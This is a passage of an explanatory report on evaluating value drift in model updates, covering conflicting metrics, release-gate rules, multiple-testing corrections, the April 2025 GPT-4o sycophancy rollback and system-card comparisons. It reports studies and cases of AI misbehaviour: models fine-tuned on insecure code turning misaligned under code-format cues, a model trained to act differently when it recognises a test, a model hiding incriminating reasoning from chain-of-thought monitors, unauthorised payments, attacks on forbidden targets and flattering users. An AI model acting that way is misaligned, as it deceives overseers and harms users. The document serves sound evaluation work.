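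Even a change in the format of a chat test can matter. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. They asked eight standard questions unrelated to code, first normally and then with a system prompt that asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

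| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, normal | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

As in Kaplan's reasoning experiment, the weights stayed the same and only the test condition changed. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are commercial models, so the problem isn't limited to small open ones. Adding up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code produced models that could pass the normal test but still fail when the prompt contained signs of code.

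The overall rate in the Python format rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rate on some questions peaked at a middle share and then fell. An evaluator therefore shouldn't reject a metric just because the rate on one question doesn't rise steadily with that share.

Dubiński and colleagues also retested a supposedly benign control, the insecure code presented as educational. GPT-4.1 trained on those examples gave misaligned answers when the questions contained cues from the training prompts. The evaluator should therefore test a control in every condition used for the harmful version, because it may be harmless in only some of them.

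### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that every test score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with measures of other traits (discriminant validity). Checking both requires at least two traits and two methods.

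Suppose an evaluator has made 40 updates to a model. For each one, they measure the change in self-interest and in compliance with harmful requests, using a judge's ratings of chat answers and the actions recorded in agent tasks. These are invented correlations between the four measures:

| | Self-interest, chat | Harmful requests, chat | Self-interest, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, chat | 0.70 | | |
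| Self-interest, agent | 0.35 | 0.20 | |
| Harmful requests, agent | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Scores from the two methods correlate moderately for self-interest (0.35) and harmful requests (0.40). Both correlations are higher than those for pairs that share neither trait nor method (0.20 and 0.15), which is some evidence that the tests measure the intended traits. But the two chat ratings correlate at 0.70, although they are meant to measure different traits. The judge may be responding mainly to something that affects all the chat answers, such as their tone. If only the chat rating for self-interest fell after an update, the evaluator couldn't be confident that self-interest had changed.

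Shared methods had an even stronger effect in one of the real examples Campbell and Fiske discuss. Schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy.

Campbell and Fiske call agreement between very similar methods reliability, and agreement between very different ones validity. Kaplan's classifier and judge scored the same reasoned replies, so their agreement is closer to reliability. The same caution applies when *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* compares its self-report scales with a standard personality questionnaire, because both rely on what models report about themselves. The comparison with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was a harder test, and there the correlation for the helpfulness-like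 trait was only 0.18.

Internal readings don't distinguish well between traits, so the name of a reading is poor evidence of which trait has changed. At 75% harmful, Qwen's readings for power-seeking, honesty, corrigibility and confidence had all reached between 56% and 71% of their full shifts. The behavioural tests separated the traits better. At 50% harmful with reasoning off, the aligned rate fell by 15.0 points on self-interest but only 2.8 on oversight.

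Public benchmarks have similar problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often correlated weakly, and some benchmarks agreed more with those of the same format than with those on the same concept. The accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that two benchmarks may agree weakly because they are based on different definitions of a concept, not because either is wrong. Their study compared different models rather than versions of one model.

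Few evaluators have enough updates of their own to fill in such a table reliably. Even with 40 updates, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.35 runs from 0.04 to 0.60, and Kaplan trained about 20 versions, split between two models. Most evaluators can instead use the method to choose a second metric, which should measure the same trait in as different a way as possible.

### How far known-dose results apply

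Kaplan's dose series comes from two small models, and most doses had only one training run. With reasoning on, drift appeared between 75% and 90% harmful training data, but that threshold may be quite different in another model. The only evidence he cites from a larger reasoning model is from Chua and colleagues (2025), who trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on harmful medical advice and found misaligned answers with reasoning on. This matches Kaplan's result at 100% but doesn't show what happens at lower doses.

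Drift that an evaluator plants may also differ from drift that an ordinary update causes. A metric that detects the effects of training on bad medical advice might miss a gradual increase in flattery. Evaluators can reduce this risk by planting the kinds of drift they are worried about, but these tests won't include kinds that nobody has thought of.

None of Kaplan's updates taught a model to conceal its drift. His judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like tests, so a model could probably have recognised them. Across the 30 self-interest questions, drift was neither higher nor lower on the more test-like ones. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains his results, but it is little evidence about a model that conceals drift on purpose. Kaplan cites one experiment closer to that case, in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently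 when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside auditor without access to the model's internals couldn't do this.

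## Deciding what to conclude when metrics conflict

Metrics can conflict because of noise, a faulty judge or a real change in values. Each calls for a different response, so an evaluator has to find the cause before deciding what the conflict means. Checking the possible causes in a fixed order helps, because a mistake at one stage can make later checks misleading. For example, an evaluator who starts by reading replies may find a convincing explanation for a difference that was only noise.

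### The order of checks

1. Noise: calculate each metric's interval from paired results, resampled by question, and its minimum detectable drift. If one metric could easily have missed the change that the other found, collect more data.
2. Changed instrument: confirm that the same judge, rubric, embedding model and prompts produced the scores for both versions. If any of them changed, rescore the saved replies.
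3. Form against content: label each reply's position and how fully it answers, then check whether the conflict remains among replies of the same type and similar length.
4. Test conditions: repeat the comparison with reasoning on and off, with different system prompts and formats, and in agent tasks.
5. Disputed items: read the replies on which the metrics disagree.

The second check should also cover the model being tested. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where the provider replaces or removes the model under an unchanged name. An auditor can't tell from a reply that either has happened. If the refusal test ran on Monday and the judged questions on Friday, the two metrics may describe different systems. Calculating as many metrics as possible from one set of saved replies removes this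 risk.

In Guo's example of the fourth check, the newer version of Claude Opus had rated far fewer conference papers as acceptable than the older one, possibly because of the prompt or the client software. When the prompt left out a sentence meant to calibrate the ratings, the older version accepted 95% of papers and the newer one 21%. When a one-line system prompt replaced the client's own, the older version's share fell to 57%, while all 24 of the newer version's ratings stayed the same. Across these tests, a single version's share changed by up to 25 points, but the gap between versions was always at least 43 points. The conditions therefore affected the size of the gap but didn't cause it.

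For the last check, the evaluator can start with the flips, since *RADE* recommends using changed outcomes to find requests that need inspection. The person reading the replies shouldn't know which version wrote each one, and should also read some items on which the metrics agree, to see whether the suspected cause is just as common there. Even if 30 randomly chosen disputed items contain no reversed position, up to about 10% of all the disputed items could still contain one, at 95% confidence.

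An explanation found this way needs a test on new questions, because traits picked for changing the most will usually change less the next time. In a preliminary run, Kaplan compared Qwen on seven traits before and after fully harmful training, and the largest drops were about 18 points on self-interest and 16 on oversight. When he wrote new questions for those two traits, the drops from the benign control were 12 and 3 points, and the oversight result was no longer clear. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent set of requests and a fresh one.

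### Four possible conclusions

After these checks, the evaluator can reach one of four conclusions.

Evaluators can conclude that an update changed the model's manner but not its values only if the distance metric clearly moved and the intervals for stance labels or harm rates rule out any change large enough to matter. A benign control that moved the distance metric just as far would strengthen the case.

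Sometimes only one trait has changed. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the aligned rate across all seven traits fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4, so the overall score showed no clear drift. Averaging had diluted the drop on the self-interest trait. The evaluator should report the trait that changed, even if the average is steady.

Some settings can also hide a change, as reasoning before answering did for Kaplan's 75% version. The conclusion then has to name the setting. Kaplan points out that operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money, so a pass with reasoning on applies only to that setting.

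If none of these fits, the result is undetermined, which is different from finding no change. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) includes this distinction in a release procedure for systems that look up documents before answering. Missing evidence can lead to a "not evaluable" result or to manual review, but never to approval.

### Conflicts over size

Two metrics may both show that a model got worse but differ on how much. Often no calculation can settle the difference, because the metrics have no common unit. Reference updates of known strength can partly substitute for one. The evaluator divides each metric's change by the change a reference update caused in the same metric, which puts all the changes on one scale.

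Kaplan reports his internal readings in this way, as shares of the shift that fully harmful training produced. The same calculation works for his other results. These are for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the benign control:

| Metric | Change at 75% harmful | Change at 100% harmful | Share of the full change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned rate, self-interest | −30.4 points | −42.9 points | 71% |
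| Judge's rating, self-interest | −1.74 | −2.28 | 76% |
| Judge's rating, harmful requests | −1.43 | −3.09 | 46% |
| Harmful medical answers | +42 points | +54 points | 78% |
| Power-seeking reading | – | – | 71% |

A drop of 30.4 percentage points and a drop of 1.74 rating points are nearly the same size on this scale. The judge's rating on harmful requests had moved less than halfway, so the update may have affected that behaviour later than the others. This smaller shift could also be noise, since each share is one uncertain number divided by another.

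A reference update can also show that two metrics responded to the same change. In the customer-service example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.01 to 0.09 bits, while the embedding distance rose only from 0.05 to 0.06. Suppose the developer builds a reference version that completely reverses its stance on 8% of the questions and otherwise stays the same. A complete reversal has a divergence of 1 bit, so the average divergence would be about 0.09 bits. If each reversal adds 0.05 to the embedding distance, as assumed earlier, the average distance would rise only to 0.054. Most of the apparent disagreement about the size of the change would then come from the embedding distance's low sensitivity to reversals.

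This scale can't always identify the dose of harmful data, because Qwen's aligned rate with reasoning on hardly changed between 0% and 75%. The scale may also not suit kinds of drift that the reference update didn't include. Even if two metrics have both moved 50% of the way, the evaluator still has to decide which behaviour matters more.

### Rules for a conflict that remains

If the checks don't resolve the conflict, the developer still has to release the update or hold it back, and that decision depends on a rule for combining the metrics. Suppose four metrics each test whether the model got worse. Each raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless updates and catches 80% of harmful changes of the kind it can detect, and their errors are independent.

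If any alarm blocks the update, the chance of blocking a harmless one is

$$1 - 0.95^4 = 18.5\%$$

If all four have to raise an alarm, they detect only $0.8^4 = 41\%$ of harmful changes. With a three-of-four vote, the figure is

$$4 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2 + 0.8^4 = 82\%$$

That figure assumes that all four metrics can detect the change. If only one can, at least two of the others have to raise false alarms for the vote to succeed:

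$$0.8\,(3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3) + 0.2 \times 0.05^3 = 0.6\%$$

| Rule for blocking | Harmless updates blocked | Harmful updates blocked if all four metrics can detect the change | Harmful updates blocked if only one can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 18.5% | 99.8% | 83% |
| Three of four | 0.05% | 82% | 0.6% |
| All four | 0.0006% | 41% | 0.01% |
| One metric named in advance | 5% | 80% | 80% if it is the right one, otherwise 5% |

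A vote works well when the metrics are repeated measurements of the same thing. Metrics of value drift often cover different behaviours, as a refusal rate, a judge of self-interest and an agent test do, so a majority vote among them would almost always miss a change that only one can detect. The any-alarm rule would catch most such changes, but a developer who used it and released an update every month would wrongly block about two updates a year.

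Only signed metrics should take part in such a vote, but *AGO AI Quality Gate* describes a way to use distance metrics in the release decision too. It assigns each metric a mode. Failing a "block" metric stops the release, failing a "review" metric sends it to a person, and an "observe" metric doesn't affect the decision. A fixed list of safety metrics always blocks, even if someone mistakenly sets one to "observe". For the customer-service model, the refusal rate could block a release while the two distance metrics triggered a review.

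Developers can also require evidence that an update is harmless instead of waiting for evidence of harm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify does this. An A/B test gives some users the new version of a product and others the old one. Spotify releases a change only if at least one success metric improves and the test shows that no guardrail metric has worsened by more than a set margin. It also requires that no metric gets significantly worse and that the experiment passes its quality checks.

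Requiring all the guardrails to pass doesn't increase the risk of releasing a harmful change, because a metric that has fallen past its margin still has only a 5% chance of passing. But it does block more harmless changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail, it will pass four independent ones only 41% of the time, and ten less than 11% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore divide the permitted 20% failure rate among the guardrails. With four, a harmless change needs a 95% chance of passing each one, which takes about 1.75 times as much data.

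The US drug regulator, the FDA, uses the term "co-primary endpoints" when a drug has to work on each of several outcomes. Blocking a model update only when every drift metric raises an alarm sets the opposite standard, because one metric without an alarm is enough to let the update through.

### Weighting and escalation

Weighting gives more influence to metrics that have performed better on updates whose effects are known. If a strong metric flags 80% of harmful updates and 5% of harmless ones, an alarm from it multiplies the odds that an update is harmful by 0.80/0.05, or 16. If a weak metric flags 30% of harmful updates and 5% of harmless ones, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, or 0.74. When the strong metric raises an alarm and three weak ones don't, the odds are multiplied by about 6.4. If one update in ten is harmful, this one has a 42% chance of being harmful,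 although it would have been released under a majority vote.

The calculation is only as good as the weights, and it treats the metrics as independent evidence. Using weights also doesn't require an automatic verdict. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and Habli, 2025) proposes a weighted set of metrics for safety-critical work, with human review when the evaluators' agreement is low.

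Han and colleagues also include escalation as a possible verdict in SURE, alongside release and block. Escalation suits unresolved conflicts because a person can look for causes that the rule doesn't cover. But it can create a lot of work, since under the earlier assumptions the four metrics would disagree on 59% of harmful updates that all of them could detect, and on 18.5% of harmless ones. The developer also has to decide in advance what happens to an update while it waits for review, because escalation provides little protection if the default is release.

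The developer should choose the rule before seeing the results. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) recommends fixing acceptance tests before building the feature they will judge, so that whoever makes the change can't adjust the tests to fit it. FDA draft guidance, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, raises the same concern about trials that fail on their planned outcomes. It allows later analyses to suggest hypotheses, but warns that a desire for success can influence which analyses researchers choose.

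### Correcting for several tests

The any-alarm rule produces many false alarms because each metric is another chance for one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so each of four metrics has to reach a p-value of 0.0125 instead of 0.05. This reduces the rule's overall false-alarm rate to about 4.9%, but with the same amount of data, each metric's chance of detecting a harmful change falls from 80% to about 60%.

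The Holm correction is less strict after the first test. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, states the procedure. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts each result as significant as long as

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha}{m - k + 1}$$

They stop at the first p-value that fails and treat all the remaining results as not significant. Suppose four metrics have these p-values and $\alpha$ is 0.05:

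| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Significant |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Significant |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.025 | Not significant, stop |
| 4 | 0.200 | – | Not significant |

Without correction, three metrics would have shown a change, and with Bonferroni only one would have. With Holm, two do, and the chance of any false alarm is still limited to 5%. But the threshold for the smallest p-value is the same under both corrections, so whenever one produces at least one alarm, the other does too. Using Holm instead of Bonferroni can therefore help an evaluator identify which metrics changed, but it doesn't affect a rule that blocks an update on any alarm.

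The correction has to cover every comparison the evaluator made. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, includes an example that ranks nine models and highlights the eight gaps between neighbours, but corrects for all 36 possible pairs. Similarly, someone who calculates twelve drift metrics and reports four has to correct for twelve. The fall in refusals for the customer-service model would still be significant after that correction. It is 3.3 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0009, which is below the strictest threshold for twelve tests, 0.0042.

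Many programs print adjusted p-values instead of thresholds. In the *evalci* example, three different gaps have the same adjusted value of 0.065, because the Holm correction makes each adjusted value at least as large as the adjusted value for any smaller original p-value. Adjusted values therefore show which results pass, but they don't precisely measure the evidence for each one.

Schultzberg and colleagues prefer Bonferroni to Holm at Spotify, despite its lower power, because Holm makes it harder to plan sample sizes and its confidence intervals are complicated and sometimes have no finite limit. An evaluator who wants to report how large an undetected drift could be has the same reason to prefer Bonferroni.

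### What correlation changes

Metrics calculated from the same replies aren't independent. If a version happens to produce several unusually bad replies, the refusal rate and the judge's rating may both fall. Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the extreme cases with five metrics:

| Result | Independent metrics | Correlation of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false alarm, no correction | 22.7% | 6.3% |
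| At least one false alarm, Bonferroni | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| All five pass a harmless change, each with 80% power | 32.8% | 76.6% |

As the correlation among the five metrics rises, they behave more like a single metric. The any-alarm rule then raises fewer false alarms but loses most of its advantage in detecting harm. The all-must-agree rule becomes less demanding. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than it needs to be.

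Real metrics probably fall between these extremes. The developer can estimate the false-alarm rate of the whole rule by applying it to many pairs of samples from the old version. This accounts for correlation between the metrics without a formula. Like any null test, it can't reveal a kind of change that all the metrics miss.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which most of its evidence favoured an update and a few people had doubts. It released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous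 version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial in isolation. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is a reason to test the combined update, but OpenAI did test it, and the results looked good:

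| Signal | What it covered | Result before release | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | No test measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure | Failures on those topics, but not flattery in ordinary conversations |
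| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model | Whether users liked the replies, but not whether the replies were good for them |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some said it felt slightly off | A change in tone and style, which they didn't identify as sycophancy |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and the test's results also included such ratings. A model trained to earn approval would probably do well on that measure even if it had only become more flattering. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

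OpenAI had to choose between the positive results and the testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that such a review involves hundreds of signals and argues that researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. A majority vote would have approved the update. A rule that sent testers' doubts to further review would have delayed it, and a test written to investigate those doubts might have found the problem.

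OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its fuller account, it said it was adding tests for sycophancy and would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, try early releases to volunteers and publish known limitations with each update.

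One case can't show that testers should always prevail. People know about this disagreement because the update failed in public. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had disliked an update that turned out well, or had approved one that turned out badly. Lambert notes that models often feel odd and that it is hard to identify what is wrong with them.

In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica adds that hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. She accepts that experts may notice subtle shifts better than benchmarks do, but doubts that their judgements are stable or very informative about risk. Experts' sense of what is appropriate may change as they learn what models can do, and may differ from person to person.

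A developer can measure how reliable its testers are by recording their verdicts before each release and comparing them with what happens later. Suppose the testers object to 12 of 40 updates, and three updates turn out to be harmful, including two of those 12. Blocking all 12 would have stopped two harmful releases and ten harmless ones. Following up each objection with a specific test would take more work, but it could have allowed many of those ten to be released. The developer also has to keep testing the updates it holds back, because otherwise it can't learn whether the objections to them were right.

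## Reporting several metrics or choosing one

An evaluator comparing two versions can base the verdict on one metric or report several. A single metric gives a clearer test of one claim, while several can detect more kinds of change. The evaluator can also do both by naming one metric in advance as the basis for the verdict and reporting the others beside it.

### The case for one metric

Naming one metric before the test commits the evaluator to a claim that the data can contradict, such as "the new version refuses harmful requests as often as the old one". That metric can also use the whole 5% allowance for false alarms. Under the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125 for four metrics, the evaluator needs 42% more questions to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same change:

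$$\left(\frac{2.50 + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2 = 1.42$$

Choosing a metric early also stops the evaluator from picking the most favourable result afterwards. Suppose an update changes nothing and four independent metrics move only by chance. On average, the best of the four will still show an improvement of about one standard error. Such selection may explain why the drop in self-interest that Kaplan measured shrank from about 18 points to 12 on new questions, although 12 is well within the first estimate's interval of roughly 7 to 30 points.

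When a developer reports the same metric at every release, readers can see whether a model has drifted slowly over several updates, which they can't tell if the metric changes each time.

### The case for several metrics

A single metric misses changes it doesn't measure. For example, Kaplan's risky financial advice made Qwen more self-interested without lowering the judge's rating on harmful requests. Reporting several metrics can also help readers judge how far to trust a good result.

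For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests, compares Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A review of the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, produced about 53% fewer flags for more serious misaligned behaviour for Astra. But other tests showed that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information in it. The drop in flags could therefore mean that Astra misbehaved less, or only that its misbehaviour was less visible.

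Tests of the models' actions help to separate these explanations. In simulated workplace software, the share of misaligned outcomes, such as unauthorised payments, fell from 18.8% to 3.4%. In a set of very hard hacking exercises, OpenAI planted easier targets that the models weren't supposed to attack. Sol attacked them in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. Less revealing reasoning can't explain these improvements, so Astra's behaviour in the tests probably improved. The tests don't show how much of the 53% drop in flags came from better behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability to recognise tests limits what such results can prove.

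OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of methods and discusses the weaknesses of each. The company uses fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that look for failures.

### Whether combined signals predict better

If metrics carry separate information, a combination should predict an update's effects better than any one of them. Sheng and Lu (2026) tested this in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, using questions that the old version answered correctly and the new version got wrong, which they call negative flips. They did not test changes in values.

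The researchers studied five updates between open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. They treated a sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because Llama 3 was much stronger. The six benchmarks covered multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Some signals, such as confidence in an answer, describe one version of the model. Others, such as the KL divergence between token probabilities or the distance between activations, compare the two versions.

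A signal can seem useful only because it repeats what the new version's confidence already shows. Sheng and Lu's added-value test checks for this in four steps:

1. Keep only the questions that the old version answered correctly.
2. Fit a formula that predicts negative flips from the new version's confidence alone.
3. Fit a second formula that uses confidence and the signal under test.
4. Compare the two formulas on questions left out of the fitting.

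They score each formula by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen negative flip a higher risk than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The added value of a signal is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{confidence + signal}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{confidence}}$$

On the main multiple-choice benchmark, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85, and most other signals added little. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two versions' answers added 0.13 to 0.18, but Sheng and Lu leave it out of their main comparison. Every question in the test started with a correct answer, so any change of answer was a negative flip, and the divergence came close to measuring the outcome itself.

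Signals that compare the versions helped more on hard mathematics and programming, though not on every update. Likelihood drift, one of these signals, measures how much more probable the new version's reply is under the new version than under the old one. On HumanEval, a small programming benchmark, likelihood drift raised the AUROC by 0.215 for one update and lowered it by 0.112 for another. These figures are rough because each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips on that benchmark.

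The best signal also varied when Sheng and Lu used the signals to choose the riskiest 10% of requests and send them back to the old version. For one update tested on school mathematics, low confidence caught 40.0% of the negative flips and token-level KL caught 26.7%. For another, tested on programming, low confidence caught none and token-level KL caught 29.4%.

Combining the signals that compare versions rarely helped. Across 30 update-benchmark pairs, the combination beat the best single signal by more than 0.01 in four cases and trailed it by more than 0.01 in six. In the other 20, the difference was 0.01 or less. Sheng and Lu conclude that one well-chosen signal is usually enough.

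But they identified the best signal after seeing the results, and separately for each pairing. On the harder mathematics benchmark, four different signals came first across the five updates. An evaluator who has to choose before an update can't do this. For a fairer comparison, the table below averages their published figures over the five updates and includes likelihood drift as a signal that stays the same throughout:

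| Benchmark | Likelihood drift every time | Best signal, chosen afterwards | Signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | −0.007 | +0.010 | −0.005 |
| MATH, harder mathematics | +0.039 | +0.074 | +0.074 |
| HumanEval, programming | +0.034 | +0.078 | +0.031 |
| MBPP, programming | +0.049 | +0.057 | +0.068 |

The combination did better than the fixed signal on two benchmarks and about equally well on the other two. Five updates are too few to establish that combining is better, but the result weakens the argument that one signal is enough.

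Combining signals in this way also requires examples with known outcomes to learn each signal's weight. In its worst case, the combination scored 0.198 below the best single signal. That case had only 43 answers, including ten negative flips, which were probably too few to learn the weights from. For values, known outcomes come mainly from updates in which someone has planted harmful behaviour. Nghiem and colleagues had such examples, and their seven trait readings worked well together only with a random forest. Sheng and Lu used a simpler formula that adds up weighted signals, so it might have missed patterns that a random forest can detect.

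### Merging metrics into one number

Reporting metrics side by side keeps each result visible. Merging them into an average can hide a change in one trait. Suppose a score averages $K$ traits with equal weights, and each trait has the same standard error $\sigma$ and independent noise. If one trait falls by $d$ and the others stay the same, the average falls by $d/K$, with a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$. The number of standard errors between the average and zero is then

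$$z = \frac{d/K}{\sigma/\sqrt{K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}} \cdot \frac{d}{\sigma}$$

Kaplan's preliminary run spread 47 questions over seven traits. Self-interest fell by 18 points, a change about three standard errors from zero. By the formula, that drop alone would put the change in the seven-trait average only about 1.2 standard errors from zero, too few for significance. The average actually fell by 2.6 points, or about one standard error. Oversight also fell, by about 16 points. With equal weights, the two drops together would have lowered the average by 4.9 points, so small rises in other traits probably offset some of the decline.

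Averaging the traits works better when an update affects all of them slightly. If all seven traits fell by the same amount, the average change would be 2.6 times as many standard errors from zero as the change in any one trait. An evaluator who expects a general decline could therefore choose the average in advance, but should still report the result for each trait.

OpenAI's workplace test of Astra reports the overall rate of misaligned outcomes and the rates for seven types. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 6.8%, and data leaks fell from 14.1% to 4.3%. The other five types also fell, so readers can see that none became more common while the overall rate improved.

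Merging metrics into one score also means deciding how much each one matters. If refusals and politeness get equal weight, an increase in politeness can offset an increase in the number of harmful requests the model answers. Readers who see only the total can't see this tradeoff or object to it.

### When another metric is only a repeat

Extra metrics add little when they tend to make the same errors. If $k$ metrics are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of $r$, averaging them reduces noise only as much as this number of independent metrics would:

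$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Four metrics with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.5 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.9, they are worth only 1.1.

Sheng and Lu tested two signals from the old version, its confidence in its chosen answer and that answer's lead over the second choice. For the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, confidence predicted negative flips with an AUROC of 0.810, and the lead did so with 0.809. Combining them gave 0.810, the same as for confidence alone.

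Kaplan's judge also gave nearly the same results as his classifier, and switching reasoning off revealed far more than adding the judge did. When the budget allows only one more measurement, testing under a new condition may therefore be better than scoring the same replies in a new way.

A closely related metric can still be useful if it differs from the first in one known way. OpenAI scores medical answers on a benchmark called HealthBench, both before and after adjusting for length. Longer answers have more chances to meet the scoring criteria, so the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers:

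$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - 2.99 \times \frac{\text{length} - 2{,}000}{500}$$

| Model | Average length | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 characters | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 characters | 55.6 | 57.0 |

The raw score fell by 2.8 points while the adjusted score rose by 0.5. Both scores come from the same answers and grades, so the adjustment for length accounts for the whole disagreement. A reader still has to decide whether shorter answers should get extra credit. If the longer answers contained useful warnings, the raw score may be the better guide.

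### How system cards compare versions

System cards usually report many metrics side by side. In Astra's card, OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, so a model can't look better just by refusing more. OpenAI also reports that Astra's alignment improved while its chain of thought became harder to monitor, without merging the two into one score.

The card gives less information about uncertainty. OpenAI prints 95% intervals for its test of known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. It also describes a worse result on hateful images as not statistically significant, though this doesn't rule out a real decline. The tables for workplace tasks and medical answers have no intervals. Readers can see that a fall from 18.8% to 3.4% is large, but they can't tell whether a half-point difference on HealthBench is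 more than noise.

The test questions may also favour the new model. OpenAI says it built its main safety benchmarks around cases that existing models handled poorly, and that its jailbreak prompts came from systems instructed to defeat earlier models. A new version could therefore score higher just because it fails on different prompts, even if it fails equally often overall. Adding randomly chosen prompts would show whether the improvement is more general.

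Comparisons across several cards are even harder. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI says it introduced harder benchmarks because models were scoring near the top of the old ones. It calls the main metric "not_unsafe" in that card and the safe completion rate in Astra's. OpenAI warns readers not to compare its latest scores with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change, and instead puts new results for older models in the same table. It also revised Astra's card less than three weeks after releasing it, correcting HealthBench scores because of a configuration error and adding results from revised alignment tests.

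Anthropic's cards also show that a verdict can depend on more than test scores. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model so far on an automated behavioural audit, where it scored better than three other Claude models on a variety of measures. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests.

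That flexibility makes a verdict harder to check. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of a later Anthropic card, Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low, but complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides borderline cases by "vibes". He also asks what score would have crossed the company's threshold for biological risk. A developer can avoid this complaint by stating the deciding metric and its limit before the test, and by explaining any later departure from them.

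### A model report

The following short report uses the invented customer-service example and follows most of the procedure that Kaplan recommends to practitioners. Its figures for the control, the unchanged version and the follow-up test are new and also invented.

Question: Did fine-tuning make the model less likely to decline harmful requests?

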